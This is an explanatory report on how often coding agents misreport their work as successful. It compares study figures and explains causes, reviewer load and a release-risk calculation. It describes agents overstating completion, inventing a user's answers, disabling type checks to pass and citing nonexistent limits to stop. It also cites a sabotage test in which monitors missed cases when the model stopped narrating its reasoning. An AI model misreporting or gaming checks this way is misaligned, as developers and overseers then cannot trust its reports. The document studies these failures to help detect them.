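The two largest categories, which occurred together in 137 cases, have close counterparts in ordinary software. Testing only a perfect cube is like testing a checkout with one product and one valid card, and the symmetric matrix is like a page that loads without an error message. Such checks can expose a fault and belong in a preflight. In the matching procedure, they would leave most of the requested items unverified, because many wrong programs would also pass them.

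The 71 cases with a shared error show that current agents sometimes test their code against their own misreading, even when they can run it and see the results. The category includes both misread requests and assumptions that the agent never checked. Sion and April may have seen no such errors because their tasks were easy enough for the agent to get right every time.

Fourteen of the 15 late edits happened in the simpler harness. It accepted a program only if the agent's most recent command had returned zero, but it didn't check that the submitted program was the one the agent had tested. Comparing their digests would have caught the difference.

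The shares describe only programs that turned out to be wrong. Hamdi and colleagues didn't examine the checks behind the correct programs, and those checks may have been just as narrow, so the figures don't show how likely a program with narrow tests is to fail. The classification is also rough. Three language models labelled each case, using definitions that the researchers developed partly by reading more than 20 of the sessions. The three agreed completely on 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the other 145.

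Because of these results, Hamdi and colleagues also tried having a second agent write the tests. It worked from the task description, without seeing the source code or the first agent's conversation, and only it could approve a program. With GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it, 93% of the programs were correct, the best result in the study. Part of the gain may have come from running the code, since the study didn't test either model working alone as an agent. Including trials in which the models swapped roles, the testers approved 170 programs, 16 of which were wrong.

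## Judging how far to trust an agent's report of success

Developers who can't trace every claim in an agent's work report need to know how often such reports are wrong. Published figures range from under 2% to 37%, mainly because the researchers counted different things. But they agree that agents mostly err by claiming too much, so a developer has more reason to check a report that a task is finished than a report that it isn't.

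### Three ways of counting wrong reports

Much of the evidence comes from one public dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that records each session and links it to the resulting commits. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. An earlier release held only 6,000 sessions, so researchers who used the dataset at different times worked with different samples.

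People who volunteer their logs are early adopters, and the dataset contains no private company code. It may also lack sessions whose output the developer threw away. A language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues estimated that this average would fall to 58.6 if developers had abandoned a fifth of all sessions without leaving a log and each of those scored zero. Missing sessions could also distort the rate of false reports.

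The 37% comes from Yang and colleagues, who drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could. They excluded reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify, which left 435. One researcher labeled each report by comparing it with the session's records up to that point, and another verified the labels. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

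A single bad claim puts a report in this group. Most reports make several claims, so a report can count as unfaithful even if most of it is accurate. Yang and colleagues reached a verdict on 2,356 claims in 409 of the reports, or nearly six per report. The bad claim may also be minor. In a session from another part of the study, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of open items had gone from 6 to 14, when it was actually 10. But 57 of the 435 reports contained three or more bad claims, which is harder to explain as a careless mistake.

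For a sample of this size, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 33% to 42%. Yang and colleagues describe the figure as a result for their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session, so a report from a session with many reports was less likely to be selected.

Tang and colleagues instead counted episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They had GPT-5.4 search for these in 20,574 sessions, of which 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from logs that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

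Of the 16,118 episodes, about 3,640 (22.58%) involved inaccurate self-reporting. For example, an agent might say that an upload or a deployment had succeeded, and the next message would show that it hadn't. At most 18% of the sessions contained such an episode. These figures exclude false reports that nobody noticed and those that a developer fixed without comment.

The lowest figure comes from the research lab Transluce, whose *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session's records support. Overselling is severe if it is blatant or has serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed or untested code into production or concealing the loss of user data. Claude Opus 5 judged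 the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for reasons to overturn each severe verdict.

Much overselling doesn't meet that threshold. In one of Transluce's examples, a user couldn't find a new link on a dashboard. The agent discovered that nobody had deployed the code, deployed it, and tested the functions behind the page with real requests. It then listed the sidebar link under "Verified working", although its request for the dashboard had only led to the login page. Transluce counts this as overselling, but considers it a close call and not severe, because the user could check the sidebar at a glance. Honest mistakes don't count as severe either, so the 1.8% normally wouldn't include an agent that misread a log and shipped a broken build in good faith.

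| Study | What the researchers counted | Sample | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports | 435 | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of developer pushback | 16,118 | Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% |
| Transluce | Sessions | 4,788 | Severe overselling | 1.8% |

A hypothetical session shows why the three figures don't conflict. The agent writes five reports. One contains a wrong file count, which the developer doesn't notice. In another, the agent says that a form works, but the developer tries it, finds it broken and complains. The developer later complains that the agent ignored a naming rule. Yang and colleagues would pick one of the five reports and have a two-in-five chance of picking an inaccurate one. Tang and colleagues would record two complaints, one of them about a false report. Transluce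 would record one session without severe overselling.

The three figures are also not independent, because all of them draw at least partly on SWE-chat. If its users are unusually careless or watchful, all three figures are skewed.

### What the wrong claims are about

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 problems that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They were able to classify 339 claims that agents had conceded after a user objected, some of them under more than one heading:

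| Kind of claim | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised the full list of findings, but the page still asked for 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported new tooltips in seven places, but in one of them it had added only preparatory code |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without ruling out the others |
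| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent edited a list on the settings page and credited the change to a different part of the program |

Only 21 of the claims misreported the outcome of a check, and 12 attributed results from one version of the work to another. These errors, the closest match to a misread log or a test of the wrong build, make up at most a tenth of the total. Much more often, the agent had done real work, and sometimes run a real check, but claimed more than the work or the check had established.

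Errors about versions may be undercounted here, because a user will quickly notice a broken form but may never learn that a test result came from an older commit.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with the records whether or not anyone had complained, and also found mismatched versions. Its benchmark has 25 tasks in which coding agents build, extend or tune other AI agents. Five models attempted the tasks in the Codex harness. An audit of 61 final reports from the building and tuning tasks found nine that the records contradicted.

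Six of the nine came from tasks in which the agent had to build a program from nothing. In four of those six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, stated that its finished program produced the required reports for both test cases it had received, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In a tuning task, the benchmark selected GPT-5.5's third version because it had scored best, but the agent's final report described features that existed only in the fourth.

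The other two contradicted feedback the agent had already received. Qwen3.6 called its web research program complete and validated, and said all citations led to their sources. One round earlier, the benchmark's judge had given the program 5 out of 100 on both test cases and found no matching citations.

### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

In 40 of the 61 reports in AgentSWE, the agent claimed that the work was complete, and in the other 21 it admitted partial completion or failure. The records contradicted nine of the 40 completion claims (22.5%) and none of the admissions.

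A developer can use this difference. When an agent reports that two tests still fail, the developer can usually believe it and hold the release, but a report that everything works needs to be checked against other evidence. The difference is also plausible on general grounds, because an agent that admits failure is claiming less, so there is less that the records could contradict.

The sample is small, though. If one admission in ten were wrong, a group of 21 would contain no wrong ones about 11% of the time. An admission may also be incomplete, since an agent can report one failing test correctly and overlook another.

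A claim can agree with the records even if the work is poor. Wang and colleagues didn't count a report as unsupported just because the delivered program later failed on cases the agent hadn't seen. In the 50 runs that started from nothing, the delivered programs averaged 11.2 points out of 100 on unseen cases, and 20 of them scored zero. In 11 runs, the program had reached at least 90 points on the cases the agent could see, but these programs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. An agent could therefore truthfully report a high score for a program that was close to useless to the developer.

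These tasks are much harder than the usual bug fix. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to score the success of SWE-chat sessions, and 87.5% scored 50 or more, so low scores are uncommon in everyday work.

False reports can also come from the software an agent delivers. In AgentSWE's extension tasks, 33 runs produced a modified AI agent that the researchers could test. In 13 of these, the modified agent reported outcomes that its own logs or files contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change to the user's files exactly once, but the record showed that the change had never reached the local copy. A team monitoring such a product through its status messages would wrongly conclude that the change had succeeded.

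### Whether agents' reports are improving

Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026, developers pushed back less often per message and inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes.

Complaints about false reports can make up a growing share of all complaints even as their number falls. If all complaints fell from 100 to 60 and those about false reports fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 25%. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and confident completion messages more than accurate reporting, which is harder to measure, but they didn't test this explanation.

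The mix of tools may account for part of the rise. Command-line agents became more common in the later months, and self-reporting problems made up 26.66% of their episodes, compared with 20.36% for agents built into code editors. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The data also ends in April 2026, before the release of the newest models. The data suggests that false reports have declined less than other errors, but it's weak evidence that they have become more frequent.

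### What a wrong report costs

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the disputed report to the last step that dealt with it. On average, the developer needed 4.29 further turns and the agent spent 12.71 minutes responding and running commands. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the developer's reading, thinking and testing between messages. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, although the faulty software may explain some of the difference.

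Lasting damage was rare in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. In 90.50% of all episodes, the only loss was effort or trust. Another 8.44% caused easily reversible damage to code or systems, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. These figures cover every kind of complaint, not just false reports. They are among the less certain results, because the severity labels came from a model and matched the experts' labels in only 64% of a test sample.

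A developer was present in these sessions. Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in 1,504 episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. An agent that deploys its own code may do so before anyone can object. Any harm that appeared after the conversation ended would also be missing from the logs, so the low damage figures don't apply to unattended releases.

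At Transluce's rate of 1.8%, a team that runs 1,000 sessions a month should expect roughly 18 with severe overselling. But Transluce found a rate of only 0.1% in 3,627 sessions from its own internal use of coding agents, which would mean about one session a month for the same team. A team with 100 sessions would have about an 84% chance of at least one severe case at the higher rate and about a 10% chance at the lower. These estimates assume that cases are independent, but in practice cases may cluster around certain users or projects.

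Nobody has shown why the two rates differ by a factor of 18. The kind of work may matter. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that its author's habits probably make overselling both more common and more visible. He often gives agents tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, and he often lets them run unattended for long periods. He offers no count, but a team that lets agents release large changes on their own would be working in a similar way and shouldn't assume that the lower rate applies.

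The count of 18 severe sessions can't be used to predict the number of bad releases. A session can count as severe for blatant misreporting even if the agent shipped nothing, and the count leaves out most releases that went wrong through an honest mistake.

### How often a false pass leads to a release

None of these studies measured how often an agent ships a build because of a false pass. To measure that, researchers would have to list the builds that agents had deployed and establish, for each one, which checks had run, what the results were, and what the agent believed when it issued the deploy command.

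SWE-chat links sessions to commits, but many commits never reach production or reach it much later through a separate process. Yang and colleagues counted false claims whether or not anyone acted on them. Transluce's severe group includes untested releases, but the published rate doesn't separate them from other severe cases. In AgentSWE, the agents handed their programs to an evaluator, and no real users depended on the result.

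The published figures can't be combined to estimate how many releases rest on a false pass. Multiplying the 37% of reports with a bad claim by the tenth of claims that concerned check results or versions gives about 4%, but the 37% comes from a random sample of reports, while the tenth comes from errors that users caught and agents admitted. Many of the sampled reports also had nothing to do with a release, and where one did follow, a CI run or a reviewer may have stopped the faulty build.

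A team can measure how often its agent reports a pass that the check results don't support. For each release, it can save the agent's report and the results from the program that ran the checks, then compare the two.

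## Telling an honest mistake from a misreport

In the invented checkout example, a filter removed the error message, so the agent never saw that the preflight had failed. An agent could also see exit status 1 and write "all checks pass" anyway. Either way, the shop gets the same half-built site, but the developer has different problems to fix.

After a mistake, the developer should make the results harder to misread, for example by removing the filter, printing the exit status on the last line or adding a missing check. After a misreport, clearer logs help little, because the agent had the right result but didn't report it. The developer then has reason to doubt everything else the agent said in that session and to recheck earlier releases that relied on its reports.

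The release gate should work the same way for honest mistakes and misreports. It has to pass or block a build before deployment, while finding out why an agent made a false claim means reading the session, often without getting a clear answer. Yang and colleagues examined 395 disputed claims that agents had already conceded, and for 56 of them the records didn't even establish the state of the work, let alone the agent's reasons for the claim. A gate that made exceptions for honest agents would ship the broken builds that those agents had misjudged.

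### Was there anything to misread?

Transluce had to separate honest mistakes from misreports when it measured severe overselling. It told the judging model to excuse a claim as an honest mistake only if the agent had something to misread, such as an exit status, a log line or part of an output. If nothing in the session could have been the source of the claim, Transluce treats it as fabrication, even when the session doesn't show what the agent believed.

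By this rule, the agent that reported "All clean" after filtering the Biome linter's output made an honest mistake. It claimed too much, but it based the claim on a line of output from an actual run.

In one of Transluce's own examples, an agent invented a user's answers. The user had started a planning procedure in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers in a file that other agents would later treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and 16 times it returned a message that the user had answered, with no answer in it. Each time, the agent's reasoning named a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. The agent then committed the file and presented a summary with a dozen product decisions. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted that it had made them up.

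The empty message could explain why the agent thought the user had replied, but not the content of the replies. A developer can apply the same reasoning to test results. An agent that sees a test command end with exit status zero and writes "the tests passed" may have misread a run that contained no tests. If it writes "212 tests passed" and that number appears nowhere in the output, it has invented the number. Specific figures are a good place to start checking, because a text search of the session shows whether they have a source.

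An agent can fabricate in this sense without planning to deceive. The agent in the planning session wrote in its own reasoning as though the user's choices were real. The developer still has to distrust its account, because the agent can evidently make up detailed results.

### Did the agent's reasoning mention the failure?

Many session records include the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted. If the agent noted a failure in its reasoning and then claimed success in its report, it had read the result correctly.

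In another session that Transluce examined, an agent considered whether to fix type errors in test files or add a comment to each file telling the type checker to skip it. It chose the comment because that was quicker, and wrote a loop to add it to files in two directories. A type check that passes after this edit does report zero errors. But if the agent cited that result as evidence that the errors were gone, it would be misreporting, because its own reasoning shows that it had turned off the check for those files.

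Reasoning that doesn't mention the failure is harder to interpret. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked an agent to set up some development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors indicating it had failed, but the agent told him the task was done. When he found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the agent knew that the script had failed. Greenblatt considers this a failure to report an important error. However, a model asked a pointed question can reread the log and find an error it had missed, so the answer doesn't prove that the agent knew about the error when it said the task was done.

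An agent's explanation of its own motives is even weaker evidence. Opus 4.5, an older Claude model, cited nonexistent time limits as a reason to stop. When Greenblatt challenged it about them, it replied that it had been looking for an excuse. He doubts that the model can observe its own workings well enough for this answer to be much better evidence than another AI's reading of the same transcript.

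Sometimes an agent leaves little reasoning to read. Digital Applied (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, cites a test of hidden sabotage. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught all the sabotage, but 9.2% went undetected when the model stopped narrating its steps. Sabotage is far more serious than a wrong test report, but a developer checking a wrong report faces a similar problem. If the reasoning doesn't mention a failure, the developer can't conclude that the agent overlooked it.

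### Did it repeat the claim after a correction?

Once a user has pointed out that the tests failed, the agent can no longer blame a misleading log. Transluce counts overselling as severe if the agent repeats the claim after the user has caught it and specifically demanded accurate reporting. Under Transluce's rules, a later apology doesn't cancel the original claim, since the user may already have acted on it.

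The commands an agent runs between being corrected and repeating its claim help distinguish an honest mistake from a misreport. In the pull-request case described earlier, the agent responded to the user's objection by pushing its work to the wrong repository again. This new attempt failed because of the same misunderstanding, which points to a mistake. A misreport would be more likely if the agent had run no command and simply repeated that the pull request was up to date.

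A developer can send one message asking whether the agent completed its full instructions, without waiting for a failure. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 often left parts of large tasks undone without mentioning it, but typically admitted this at once when he asked that question. He takes this as a sign that the model doesn't lie when asked directly, and that it may have known at some level that the work was incomplete. An admission is a good reason to hold the release, but a "yes" proves much less, since an agent that misread the log would give the same answer.

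### Why agents lean towards claiming success

If wrong reports were random slips, agents would sometimes report a failure that hadn't happened. In the AgentSWE audit, though, the records contradicted only claims of completion, never admissions of failure. There are several possible causes, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Possible cause | How it could lead to false claims | Support |
|---|---|---|
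| Training rewards passing tests or complete-looking work | The score doesn't depend on whether the report is accurate | A plausible explanation from researchers, without a direct test |
| Graders credit confident language | The model learns to add assurances of success | Experiments on related systems, with mixed results |
| Long contexts | The agent wraps up early as the session grows | One heavy user's observations |
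| Pressure to finish | The agent treats a deadline or budget as a reason to stop | The same user's observations |

Training-based explanations start from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader only runs tests, a false sentence in the final report doesn't lower the score. If the grader reads the work but can't easily check it, an agent that silently skips the hardest part may score higher than one that reports skipping it. Greenblatt thinks this is the main cause of the behaviour he sees. Tang and colleagues make a similar, untested suggestion about training.

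The experiments on graders come from neighbouring research. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, which trained a model to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. This shows that a judge can reward unfounded claims of success and that training can reinforce them. But the model was imitating tools, not reporting on its own coding work.

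They also cite SALMON, a project whose assistant began adding notes that called its own answers helpful or perfect. The developers responded with a principle against the assistant judging its own performance.

But in another study they cite, Zheng and colleagues submitted the same persuasive text in reply to every question in AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model picks the better of two answers. The text contained nothing about the questions, and it won less than 1% of comparisons. More structured attacks on the judge did much better. So a confident tone isn't always enough to persuade a grader, and its effect probably depends on the grader and on what else the answer contains.

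The evidence on long contexts and pressure is Greenblatt's experience. A model's context window limits how much text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Opus 4.5 had room for 200,000 tokens and would often declare a task finished just before it ran out. Opus 4.6 had room for a million, and similar behaviour tended to appear at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded finishing early because running out of room could mean failing the task.

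He also found that agents used any mention of time or budget as an excuse to stop, so he now avoids wording that implies hurry. He didn't run controlled comparisons, and his tasks changed around the time he switched models. A team that suspects the same problem could give its agent identical tasks with and without a deadline and compare the reports.

### Greenblatt's account of apparent success

Greenblatt calls the overall pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that across many kinds of work, the AI tries to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects this comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training and from motivated reasoning, in which the model reasons its way to a convenient conclusion. He doesn't think the models have a coherent hidden goal or intend sabotage.

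Greenblatt's most detailed example is close to a false pass. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The agent added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. The agent described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which hid how little of the conversion it had done. It also ran none of the tests the plan called for, and the program didn't work when he tried it.

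A misunderstanding could explain part of this, but the omissions all made the work look better. Greenblatt has noticed the same tendency in how agents test. They avoid testing the whole program from start to finish, even when he asks for it, and prefer small tests they can be confident of passing. He thinks failed tests may have coincided with low scores in training, though he allows that the models may just be bad at this kind of testing.

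In another case, his software allowed the agent to stop only after it printed a statement that it had completed a checklist. The agent sometimes printed the statement when it wasn't true. The statement concerned the agent's own actions in the same session, so the error didn't come from a misleading log.

### The case for plain error

An agent with no wish to look successful would still report more false passes than false failures, because software tools hide failures more often than they hide successes. A filter can drop the error line, a pipeline can replace a failing exit code of 1 with a 0, or a test program can find no tests and show nothing alarming. Few common faults make a successful check look like a failure, and those that do usually prompt the agent to investigate.

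Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment with outdated test commands fits this reading. An agent aiming only for a pass could have stopped at the empty run, but almost all the agents went on to run real tests. This result is also consistent with Greenblatt's account, because he expects the problem mainly on large tasks that are hard to check, and rerunning a test takes little effort and is easy to verify.

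Greenblatt concedes that many of his examples could be innocent mistakes that more capable models would stop making. He also hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. His account rests mostly on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which several newer models have since replaced. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones.

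When a preflight has a few clear results, the developer should first assume plain error and look for a filter, a missing tool or an old build. Greenblatt's account deserves more weight when the task is long and its completion is a matter of judgement. In that case, the developer should look for parts of the request that are missing from the agent's report, especially the difficult ones.

### What developers ask of their models

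In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. Anthropic also treats it as dishonest to deliver weaker work while pretending otherwise. OpenAI's Model Spec has a default rule against misleading users, whether by making statements the model knows to be untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding.

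An agent that skips a failing test and doesn't mention it would break both sets of rules. An agent that misreads a log and reports a pass in good faith wouldn't be lying under either, although Anthropic's request that it be honest about its confidence should at least discourage it from sounding certain. Even agents that followed both documents perfectly would therefore sometimes report that checks had passed when they hadn't.

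### What the system cards measure

Anthropic's system cards include some direct measurements of honest reporting. In a test from the June card, cited by Digital Applied, 4.6% of Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The older model's rate is so high that the test cases were probably chosen to provoke dishonest summaries, so neither figure should be read as a rate for everyday work, but the drop is still large. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the card from May, the blogger thezvi also saw a clear improvement in honesty, especially when the model works as an agent.

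In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that the model still exaggerates how complete its work is. This is more relevant here than the cards' better-known verdict on misalignment. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, but a model can deserve that rating and still tell a developer that untested code works.

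Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), testers found that the models communicate more clearly than their predecessors. That should make their reports easier to check, but a clear report can still be wrong. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk remains low. He also quotes a finding from the card's biology tests that Mythos 5.2 overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. An honest report would pass on that misjudgement of the work.

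Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new models, more often than any other recent Claude model, said they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, its honesty score will overstate how honestly it reports at work.

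## Why false passes reach production

When an agent wrongly believes a check passed, the mistake can still be caught before it harms anyone. A reviewer may open the test log, the new version may crash when it starts, or an alert may go off soon after the release. False passes reach production when none of these happens, partly because of the agent and partly because of how teams review and run their software.

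### One agent supplies all the evidence

Three checks catch more faults than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose an author, a tester and a reviewer each miss one serious fault in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss about one fault in a thousand. If they share a misunderstanding, they could all miss as many as one in ten.

When an agent writes, tests and reports on its own code, agreement between the code, tests and report looks like confirmation, even though all three come from the same agent.

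Adding a second agent doesn't automatically provide an independent check. In one case, Mythos 5 wrongly linked an unrelated alert to the release it was monitoring, based on a claim from a sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log*, Mythos 5 repeated the claim without comparing the times of the alert and the release, so the two agents' apparent agreement was not extra evidence for the link.

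### Reviewers see the claim more easily than the evidence

Many teams rely on a colleague to review a change before it goes out. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those who answered the question, 40% said that at least half the pull requests they reviewed lacked evidence of adequate testing. This had become more common since AI began helping to write code according to 34%, and less common according to another 34%. Weak evidence of testing is therefore a long-standing problem in code review, and agents' changes now go through the same process.

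Pull request descriptions have improved. Among respondents, 47% said descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20% said this happened more often. But 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. A clear, complete description probably makes it more tempting for reviewers to skip the test log, even when the author doesn't understand the change.

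Reviewers can also no longer rely on an author's track record to decide how closely to read the code. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because a reviewer can't tell how carefully the author checked the agent's code.

Many reviewers use AI. Among respondents who described how they used it for review, 79% used it to understand the pull request. If the tool works from the author's description, its summary can repeat a false claim about the tests. In an example from Anthropic's June system card, Mythos 5 wrote that a pull request was "verified by tonight's run", although it had changed the code after the run. A reviewer could not tell from that wording that the code had changed since the run.

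Developers who distrust AI code don't always check it. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Of those surveyed, 96% said they didn't trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. This survey and the one by Newman and colleagues both rely on self-reports, and only 9% of the people invited to the Newman survey gave usable answers.

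### How much a false pass adds to the risk

A short calculation shows what happens when a team relies on the agent's word. It needs three numbers:

- d is the share of builds that are broken before any check runs.
- m is the share of broken builds that the checks miss even when they run properly.
- f is the share of the other broken builds that the agent still reports as passed, because it misread the result, never ran the check or ran it on another version.

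The calculation assumes that good builds always pass and that the agent always reports them as passed. The chance that a build reported as passed is broken is then:

```
d(m + (1 - m)f) / (1 - d + d(m + (1 - m)f))
```

The numerator of this fraction is the number of broken builds that get through, either because the checks miss them or because the agent reports a pass that the checks don't support. The denominator is that number plus the number of good builds.

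Suppose a team makes 1,000 builds, with d = 0.20 and m = 0.10. These values, and those for f in the table, are assumptions. Then 800 builds are good and 200 are broken. The checks miss 20 of the broken builds and can catch the other 180.

| False-pass rate f | Broken builds the checks miss | Other broken builds reported as passed | All builds reported as passed | Share of these that are broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
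| 0 | 20 | 0 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 9 | 829 | 3.5% |
| 0.30 | 20 | 54 | 874 | 8.5% |

Better tests help much less when the agent misreports their results. If the agent never reports a failed test run as a pass, improving the tests so that they miss 1% of broken builds instead of 10% cuts the risk from 2.4% to about 0.25%. If the agent reports 30% of failed runs as passes (f = 0.30), the same improvement cuts the risk only from 8.5% to 7.1%.

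The formula also treats every build alike, which may understate the risk. Suppose half the builds are easy, with d and f both at 0.05, and half are hard, with d = 0.35 and f = 0.55. The averages are still 0.20 and 0.30, but 11.9% of the builds reported as passed are now broken, because the agent misreports most often on the hard builds, which also break most often.

Adding a second reviewer who reads only the agent's report would not lower the risk that a shipped build is broken. With f at 0.30, the agent makes the same claim in all 874 reports, so the reviewer can't tell which 74 builds are broken. Approving every build leaves the risk at 8.5%. Sending back a random tenth of the builds would stop about seven broken ones and 80 good ones, and the risk among the rest would still be 8.5%.

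A reviewer who opens the check records can stop the 54 builds whose records show a failure, a missing run or the wrong version, which brings the risk back to 2.4%. The other 20 still get through because their checks did pass. A careful reader may do slightly better than the calculation suggests, because a report sometimes contains a clue, such as mentioning two steps when the preflight has four.

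### Code arrives faster than people can review it

Opening the record takes time, and reviewers have less of it for each change. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

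The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many to review. The pull requests had also grown, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
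| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for close reading and to approve most of the extra changes with just a click. But a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, so the figures measure a decline in visible scrutiny, not how closely anyone read.

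He and colleagues didn't find the expected increase in faulty code getting through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

These measures would miss many false passes, though. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo the change, and the study didn't measure production incidents. The share of undone changes can also fall simply because the total number of changes grows quickly. The study therefore shows that a safeguard weakened at one company, but not that more broken builds reached its users.

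Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. In a typical quarter, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author was about eight percentage points lower when the code was traceably AI-written in whole or part. People also wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines than before, whether or not AI had written the code.

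At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 41% of respondents said that at least half the time they felt pressure to review faster, and 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry.

Most respondents who used AI for review thought it made their reviews better and faster. But they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't use it, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

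### Production differs from the place where the tests ran

The same build can work on the agent's machine and fail in production. The two environments may differ in operating system, data, settings or connected services, and a test can only check the code against the environment it runs in.

In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, Meiklejohn describes such a failure in an app for following live concerts. A background program was supposed to check once a minute for shows whose start time had passed and switch them from "scheduled" to "live". That switch also opened the chat and notified fans. The feature went into production on 21 March 2026 and didn't switch a single show.

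The program needed a file of time-zone data to work out the local time at each venue. Many computers have this file, but the production servers ran Alpine Linux, a deliberately small operating system that omits it by default. Every time-zone lookup came back empty, so the program skipped every show without recording an error. A one-line change added the missing data.

The production data was also incomplete. Of 684 scheduled shows, 204 had no map coordinates and 176 had no start time. The program ignored any show that lacked either, but a test using a few shows with both would have passed.

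A passing result can also become outdated when other developers change the main code. Meiklejohn recounts in *Babysitting the Agent* how an agent shipped a pull request that had passed CI against an old version of the main code. The result was accurate for that version, but the main code had since changed, and the combined code failed after the merge.

Some of these faults are hard to see even in the code itself. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, describes code that an AI assistant wrote for the company. The code looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. Loker said it might have passed a quick review and would have brought down the production database. CodeRabbit caught it before release.

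### A missing feature raises no error

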